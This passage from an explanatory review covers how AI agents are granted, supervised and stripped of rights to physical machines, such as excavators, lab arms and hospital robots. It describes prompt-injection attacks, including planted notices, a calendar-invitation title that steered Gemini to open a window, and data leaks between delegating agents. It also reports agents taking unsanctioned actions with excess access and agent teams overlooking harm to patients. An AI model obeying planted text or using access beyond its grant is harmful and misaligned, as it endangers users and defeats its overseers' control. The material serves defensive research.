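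The rule is harder to follow when one service grants the approval and another controls the device, because no single operation covers both. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that soon expires but stays valid until then, even if somebody withdraws the approval. If the reservation lasts 5 seconds and each service's clock may be off by 0.1 seconds, a movement could start 5.2 seconds after the reservation was issued. The movement then takes more time, and a check at the start gives no protection while it is under way.

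### An excavator that loses its permission

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, designed a system that keeps checking after the machine has started to move. They tested it on a simulated 30-tonne excavator. A language model may propose where to dump soil, but a human operator decides which sites are open and can close one at any time. The system works in four stages:

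1. **Approval.** Trusted software turns the proposal into an exact motion and checks it against the operator's rules and the machine's limits. The gateway then issues a lease that works once. The lease is tied to that motion, the excavator's current state and the current version of the rules.
2. **Dispatch.** Just before the motion starts, the gateway checks the lease, the motion and the operator's permission again. It locks the rules and permissions while it does so, so nobody can withdraw the right between the check and the start. The joints may have drifted since approval, but only by about 6°.
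3. **Supervision.** Every 10 ms, a monitor checks that the permission still holds and that the joints are following the approved motion.
4. **Stop.** If the permission has gone, the software computes a stopping motion. The excavator needs a new lease before it can resume work.

The stopping motion for each joint is a fifth-degree polynomial, u(τ) = c₀ + c₁τ + … + c₅τ⁵, where τ is the time since the stop began. Its six coefficients are chosen so that the joint's position, speed and acceleration match their planned values at the moment of withdrawal, and the joint ends at a chosen position with zero speed and zero acceleration. In that position, the bucket is curled back if necessary to hold its load. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the shortest one that passes checks on joint limits, acceleration and hydraulic flow at 41 points along the motion.

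The researchers first tested only the decision to start a motion, using 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. The full system accepted every legitimate request and started no unauthorised motion, though 48 of the attacks could not have caused one under any of the designs compared. Another gateway made the full checks at approval but rechecked only the token at dispatch, and it allowed 120 unauthorised starts. In those cases the token was genuine, unexpired and unused, but since approval somebody had withdrawn the permission, changed the rules or substituted another motion, or the machine's state had changed.

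A stricter gateway required the excavator to be in exactly the same state as at approval. It stopped all the attacks but also rejected 24 legitimate requests because the machine had drifted by 4 mm.

In the second part of the study, the simulated excavator carried loads of 1.0 to 1.7 tonnes. The operator closed the dump site at one of ten moments after the motion started, under four sets of digging conditions.

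| Response to the closure | Most soil left in the closed site | Peak torque in a loaded swing, as a share of the nominal limit | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after dispatch | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze the motion | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s |
| Computed stop | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s |

Dumping began about 11 seconds after the start. When the site was closed before then, both freezing and the computed stop kept it completely clear. When it was closed during dumping, the computed stop reduced the largest spill from 1.23 m³ to 0.33 m³, including soil already in the air. A similar stop without the bucket curl left up to 0.51 m³.

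Freezing the motion left even less soil, but doing so during a loaded swing strained the machine. The swing motor was at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the excavator swung back by almost 25°, compared with 0.05° for the computed stop. An engineer might therefore freeze the motion while the bucket is emptying and use the computed stop during a swing, though the researchers didn't test that combination. With the computed stop, the excavator could still turn another 33° before coming to rest, so people inside that arc would remain in danger after the right was withdrawn.

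All these results come from simulation, and the loaded tests used scripted proposals instead of a live language model. More importantly, the simulation paused the excavator while the software computed the stop, which took a median of 142 ms. A real excavator would keep swinging or dropping soil during that time, so the computed stop would start from a position the machine had already left. Faster code would help, and so would preparing the next stop while the machine is still working normally. A stop is also guaranteed to follow a withdrawal only if the search finds an acceptable one. It always did in these tests, but a machine close to an obstacle might not have one.

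### Letting a hardware step finish

HACP, the protocol for small computers and the devices wired to them, intervenes less. A cancelled task runs until its current step yields, and Sun forbids the server to kill a step solely because of a cancellation if the step has begun a hardware transaction, such as sending a value to a chip. This is sensible for short messages, because half a message could leave the chip with the wrong setting, and waiting for the rest usually takes only milliseconds.

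The rule is much less suitable for long movements. If an operator registered "empty the bucket" as a single step, the rule might prevent cancellation until the bucket was empty. HACP recommends a time limit for each tool, but an operator would also have to divide a long movement into short steps with a safe stopping point after each.

Cancelling a task in HACP doesn't undo the steps that have finished. If one of them switched on a heater, the heater stays on. A tool can declare that it supports rollback, but no core method requests a rollback. If an agent disappears, the server closes its session after 300 seconds of inactivity by default and cancels its tasks, but HACP doesn't require the server to put the hardware into a safe state.

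### Who controls the machine afterwards

The international standard for electrical equipment on machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop, which *ARC-2* summarises. The last column applies them to the flask of acid.

| Category | Action | Likely effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cut the power immediately | the arm may sag or the gripper may open |
| 1 | brake under control, then cut the power | the arm stops smoothly, but the gripper may then open |
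| 2 | brake under control and keep the power on | the arm stops and the gripper keeps its hold |

Even a controlled stop isn't always the best response. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a legged robot that may fall if it freezes mid-stride. *ARC-2* recommends letting a system reach a safe intermediate state, for example by setting a load down at the nearest safe point, before reducing its authority further. An immediate Category 0 stop remains available for breaches of the most important safety limits.

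Putting the flask down takes several movements, and the transport agent has just lost the right to make them. Another program must therefore have that right, and everyone must know which one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that unless the system explicitly records a transfer of control, each party may expect the other to act.

The Simplex architecture settles this in advance by combining a complex controller that is not fully trusted with a simple, safe one (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). A monitor selects which controller's commands reach the machine. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous.

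Nesti and colleagues built one for a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. A neural network normally balances it, but runs on a separate copy of Linux with no direct access to the motor. The network sends its commands to the safe part of the system, which contains the monitor and the simple controller and can ignore the network at any time. In effect, the safe part has the right to the motor throughout, so withdrawing control from the network doesn't involve transferring a right during an emergency.

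The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still save the pendulum. The pendulum's state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers calculated a matrix P such that the simple controller should be able to recover from any state in which

xᵀPx < 1

This number is close to 0 when the pendulum is nearly balanced and rises as the pendulum gets closer to falling. The monitor calculates it every 2 ms. If the number reaches 1, or if the neural network's commands arrive late, the simple controller takes over. The network gets control back only when the number falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. When somebody pushed the real pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, and the simple controller regained it.

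The estimate of the safe region is cautious but not certain. The researchers varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no unsafe state inside the region, though they acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee there are none. They also didn't include a prediction of the next state. A full guarantee would require one, because a single bad command could take the pendulum past the point of recovery between two checks.

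A Simplex monitor normally switches to the simple controller when the machine's state becomes risky, whereas a chemist may withdraw a right at any moment. The design can handle both because the monitor always keeps the machine in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Returning control automatically makes sense after a push, but after a withdrawal it would overrule the chemist. The gateway should then wait for a new grant, as it does in the excavator study.

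*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't need to be able to do the complex one's job. In the laboratory cell, it might only need to lower the flask onto a reserved spot, switch off the heating block and keep the fan running. It would need rights to all four devices, and those rights must not derive from the planning agent's grant, because cancelling everything derived from that grant would then disable the fallback too. An engineer should issue them separately when setting up the machine.

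The main drawback of Simplex is that the complex controller may enter only states from which the simple one can recover, and a cautious estimate of those states can restrict it severely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, switch between several safe controllers to give the complex one more freedom. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes other variants, including one in which the two controllers share some information to avoid unnecessary takeovers.

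A safe region and the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed are both much harder to work out for an arm near people than for a pendulum. If somebody is leaning on the reserved spot when the chemist withdraws the right, the fallback has to put the flask somewhere else or keep it in the gripper until the person moves.

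## Experiments and incidents with AI agents as holders of rights

A language model receives instructions and information through the same channel, so planted text can lead an agent to misuse a right it properly holds. Researchers have therefore tested checks that should work even when such text misleads the model.

### A safe delivery to the wrong room

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is clear and the robot can keep to its speed limit, so a check for physical safety would accept the new plan even though nobody with authority over the delivery has approved it.

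Their remedy starts with a mission token, which the operator signs before the robot sets off. It lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, an expiry time and any conditions on the robot's state. The language model may propose any action. A separate program puts the proposal into a fixed format, and two gates check it:

- The authorisation gate verifies the signature and compares the action with the token.
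- The safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe in the robot's current state.

The robot acts only if both gates accept. Each value in the proposal carries a label for its source, such as the operator, the camera or a retrieved document. Text from the camera can help the model to plan, but it can't change the destination. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction for agents in general, between information that may inform a decision and a source that may grant authority. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission before the robot can deliver the medicine.

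Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised but physically harmless actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. The safety gate alone accepted all 18, while the system with both gates accepted only the seven legitimate actions.

They then had two language models plan missions while an attacker controlled some of the models' input, such as text in the camera's view. The attacks either followed a fixed template or came from another model that revised them after each response. Each cell shows the number of trials, out of ten, in which the planning model proposed an unauthorised action.

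| What the proposal changed | Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed | Claude Haiku 4.5, revised | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as the destination | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Numerical limit | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Treated an observation as an order | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Used an extra tool or sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 | 12 | 50 | 36 |

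The authorisation gate rejected all 109 of these proposals, and its results were the same for both models. The models differed so much in their own caution that a laboratory relying on it could lose most of its protection by switching models.

But the 109 rejections provide less evidence than 109 independent tests would. The gate makes a fixed comparison, so ten trials in which the model picks the wrong container mostly retest the same few lines of code. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would obstruct real work. The trials also used only symbolic actions, with no real or simulated robot.

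In one early run, the gate accepted a return to base that the operator hadn't intended, because nobody had written into the policy that the robot should return only when its battery was low. After the researchers added that condition, the gate rejected the same action.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can get an unauthorised action past the gate only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same cryptographic hash. The proof assumes that the gate compares the fields correctly and has accurate information about the robot. If the positioning system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

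An attacker can also try to stop the robot instead of redirecting it. The possible attacks listed in the paper include false warnings that keep a robot waiting, but the trials with live models did not include them. A strict gate offers little protection against this kind of attack, because refusing a robot's commands also leaves it standing still.

### Rules that a model writes for itself

AuthGuard-R needs an operator to confirm each mission. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for most of that work. The model reads the user's request and writes rules that permit or forbid calls to a tool with certain arguments. An ordinary program then blocks every call that the rules don't permit.

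The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more about the task. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new rules take effect automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. If the heating agent's rules allow up to 80 °C, a new limit of 60 °C applies at once, while a limit of 95 °C must wait until the chemist approves it. This applies the principle of attenuation to one agent's rights over time.

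On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) quotes Progent's revised AgentDojo results, in which task completion fell only slightly without attacks, from 79.4% to 76.3%, and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% during them.

Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% with a simulated careless user who accepted every request. The solver's comparison therefore blocked nothing in that test, and the protection came from the rules the model wrote. With careful manual approval, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the rule changes needed a decision.

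Progent did less well in Xu and colleagues' tests of high-risk actions, where it let through 11.0% of unauthorised first actions. Its protection depends on which actions an attacker wants and how well the model has predicted them.

### Keeping planted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the text that might mislead it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

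1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps and tool calls.
2. A second model reads documents and other untrusted material, but can't issue instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

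CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though a tag only describes a piece of data and doesn't give a program the right to use anything.

This design would suit a heating protocol, because the chemist knows the steps in advance. It would suit the transport agent less well, because if the agent finds a flask lying on its side, the program can deal with it only if the planning model included a branch for that case.

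The results also show how difficult it is to plan everything beforehand. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7 in which very few attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but often because the agent did so little. A robot arm that hardly moves would be secure in the same way. In 5,581 attacked cases, both the attack and the user's task failed, and in 4,706 of those the agent had made at most two tool calls.

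CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on a benchmark in which a lead agent divides professional tasks among four specialists. Using CaMeL for every agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

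They also found that two agents that are each secure alone can become insecure when one delegates to the other. Suppose the planning agent reads a customer's note about a sample and includes part of it in its instructions to the heating agent. The planning agent's copy of CaMeL treats the note as untrusted data, but the heating agent's copy treats everything from the planning agent as a trusted request. Text planted in the note can therefore change the heating agent's plan.

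Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three office agents. An attacker who could influence a database entry got the agents to send private data about job applicants to an outside address. The researchers also proved that the weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents are free to base their instructions to each other on tool output.

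Their remedy uses two channels between agents, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction channel, and the tags stay attached to the data when it moves to the next agent. This stopped the few attacks that still succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded without and with it | Change in tasks completed |
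|---|---|---|
| Progent, with GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | −3.1 points |
| CaMeL for each agent, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | −21.6 points |
| CaMeL with two channels, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.0% | −24.8 points |

The rows can't be ranked fairly, because the models differ and the changes in task completion for CaMeL come from the professional tasks. The 12.9% is an average of results that range from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the benchmark.

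The researchers tested CaMeL without policies on data, so the zero means only that planted text added no steps to a plan. If the laboratory's program reads a temperature from a label and sends it to the heater, a false label can change the temperature without changing the plan, so the gateway's 80 °C limit is still necessary.

### Teams in which nobody checks the result

When the planning agent lends out the arm and the heating block, it also divides the work, and an agent may behave less responsibly with part of a job than with all of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the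 agents had to choose between the two targets.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer had one part of the program to write. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had an average detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

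On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from one agent, or even from one team, is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do in another team.

The researchers used a language model to annotate the transcripts. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap in a statistical model covering all five Claude models. The link was weaker for the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to leave a problem to somebody else.

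A chain of delegation could easily have the same effect. For example, the transport agent might put a flask on the block and the heating agent might then warm the flask to 80 °C. Both would be acting within their rights, but neither is assigned to check that the sample survives. The programmers in the study shared a workspace and had tools for editing its files, so missing permissions don't seem to have been the main obstacle. They tended to keep to their assigned tasks. Narrow rights could make this worse, because an agent that did notice a problem might be unable to fix it.

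Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This brought the teams close to the single agents' results in most cases.

The remedy conflicts with dividing rights narrowly, because the responsible agent needs broad ones. If planted text misled that agent, it could do much more damage than an agent with narrow rights. A laboratory could let the responsible agent read every sensor and start the safe fallback, but not start any heating. This compromise may work less well than the remedy in the study, where the agent could repair problems as well as stop things. The study used only Claude models and had no physical tasks.

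Bucci and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each loan. This helps an investigator after an accident, but it doesn't make the planning agent check the flask.

### The calendar invitation

In August 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) described attacks on Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an attack on Gemini in which the attacker could influence only the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar, which led it to operate devices in the user's home through Google Home, including lights and a window. The attack didn't work every time. Researchers staged it, so it shows that the route existed but not that criminals used it.

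Gemini was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. The user had connected Gemini to the window, but the attacker had no right to it and could only send an invitation. The attacker still had more influence than Tymshare's customer, who couldn't choose what the compiler did. The attacker also didn't need a chain of linked home automations.

Hardy's remedy would work here if the assistant could use only the rights that came with each request. A question about tomorrow's meetings would come with only the right to read the calendar, so the same title could not have made the assistant open the window. Progent's rules limit rights in roughly this way, although a model has to work out which rights the question requires.

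The researchers reported their findings to Google, which deployed defences against the attacks. More broadly, Google uses filters for planted instructions and asks the user to confirm some sensitive actions before they are carried out. Confirmation suits a window that opens twice a day, if the request names the window and the user reads the request. It would be useless for a robot arm that needs a new command every few milliseconds. A person would have to approve the arm's whole task in advance, as in AuthGuard-R.

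### Access that the testers did not intend

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government. In a July 2026 evaluation of AI agents acting in software, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. They had wider access than the testers had intended.

Agents took an unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but this percentage counts only the runs in which they used their excess access. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible. If all 122 runs had the same access, they all had the same fault, including the 112 in which no agent took an unsanctioned action. Similarly, an unguarded service port on a heating block is a fault even on days when no agent uses the port.

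In both cases, as in the controlled tests, the danger came from access that the agents already had. Gemini operated the window through a connection that the user had set up, and the agents in the UK evaluation had more access than anyone meant to give them, so neither case required a forged token. The tests and cases don't establish a general failure rate. In AuthGuard-R's trials alone, the share of attacks that misled the model ranged from 18% to 83%.

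### Whether to give agents direct rights at all

The simplest precaution is to give an AI agent no right to the actuator. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The agencies advise that language models in particular should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They also recommend human oversight and designs that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations.

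The evidence from agents supports this caution. A model that follows a false notice in most trials shouldn't decide when to open a chlorine valve. An operator can still get much of the benefit of using the model by letting it read measurements and suggest settings, while a person or a fixed program sends the commands.

Bucci and colleagues expect people to share secrets when official access is too limited, which is the argument for offering narrow grants. An engineer who wants an agent to adjust a pump, but cannot lend it that one right, may give it the password for the whole control system. A grant for one pump, within a fixed range and for the next hour, is much safer, and the engineer can withdraw it without changing the password for everyone.

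The agent doesn't need to see a password, because a separate program can keep the credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which the program also checks that the user has approved the exact operation before carrying it out.

This argument is strong against shared passwords but weaker against the guidance, which would also reject a shared password for a safety-critical pump. The choice depends on the worst command that the grant allows. A narrow grant is reasonable if the worst an agent can do is overheat a cheap sample, but if a permitted command could injure someone, even a perfect record of who sent it would not prevent the injury.

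AuthGuard-R requires more approvals for riskier actions. One operator may be enough for a public corridor, while a restricted area also needs a supervisor, and switching off a safety interlock needs several people. A separate program classifies each action, so the language model can't reduce the number of approvals by describing the action differently.

### Harmful use of a valid right

Shi and colleagues left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of their tests of Progent, both of which steer the agent towards a legitimate hotel other than the one it should have chosen. They considered these attacks unrealistic and outside Progent's scope, since an attacker who controls the hotel's information could change it directly, and even a person couldn't detect the difference. That is a fair reason to exclude them from a test of access control, but the attack success rate of 1.0% therefore excludes attacks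 in which every action is within the agent's rights.

Singh and Srinivasa studied a similar problem with an agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. An attacker could influence files the agent read, and in some runs the agent added a secret to its upload. Blocking the network prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. Allowing requests to the approved service restored the legitimate uploads but also let the secrets through, because the rule checked only where the data went, not what it contained.

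They then tried a rule that specified the exact content of a permitted upload. It blocked both attacks, but also two legitimate reports that differed only in formatting. After they changed the rule to ignore formatting, it accepted both reports and still blocked the attacks. That last test had only four runs, but the result makes sense, because a precise grant leaves less room for misuse as long as somebody can write down the correct content in advance.

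*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) similarly ties each approval to one complete request, so changing the recipient cancels the approval. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, this reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. A policy that is too coarse can still allow an action with the wrong person or object, and Ma and Schmid don't claim that every allowed action is what the user wanted.

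For the heating block, the equivalent would be a grant to warm flask 7 to 55 °C for four minutes, starting at 10:15. A misled agent would have almost no way to do harm with this grant, but it would also have so little to decide that a timer could do the job. Laboratories use an AI agent because they can't specify every step, so its grants have to leave some choices open, and the agent can make those choices badly.

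Organisations also give people permissions they could misuse, and they tolerate this for reasons that don't carry over well to software. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an employee may have the access and permission to do something and still hold back because it would be wrong in the circumstances. Professional duties, supervision and the fear of losing a job encourage this restraint. An agent has no job to lose, but an organisation can build some of the other controls into software, for example by requiring a second approval.

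Shajari proposes reducing an agent's rights whenever the evidence that justified them no longer applies, even if the agent hasn't changed. A trading agent that testers approved for calm markets would lose some of its freedom in a crash. In a laboratory, a heating agent that had been reliable with water-based samples could lose the right to work unsupervised when the chemist switched to flammable solvents. Shajari tested the idea only with simulated trades.

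Rules like this can remove a right that has become too risky, and the repeated checks in the excavator study can stop a movement once its permission is no longer valid. Neither helps if an agent with a valid permission chooses the wrong action. Suppose the chemist's grant covers flasks 1 to 12, at up to 80 °C, until 14:30. If flask 7 contains a protein that breaks down at 60 °C and the grant has no separate limit for it, the gateway will accept a command that heats the sample enough to ruin it.
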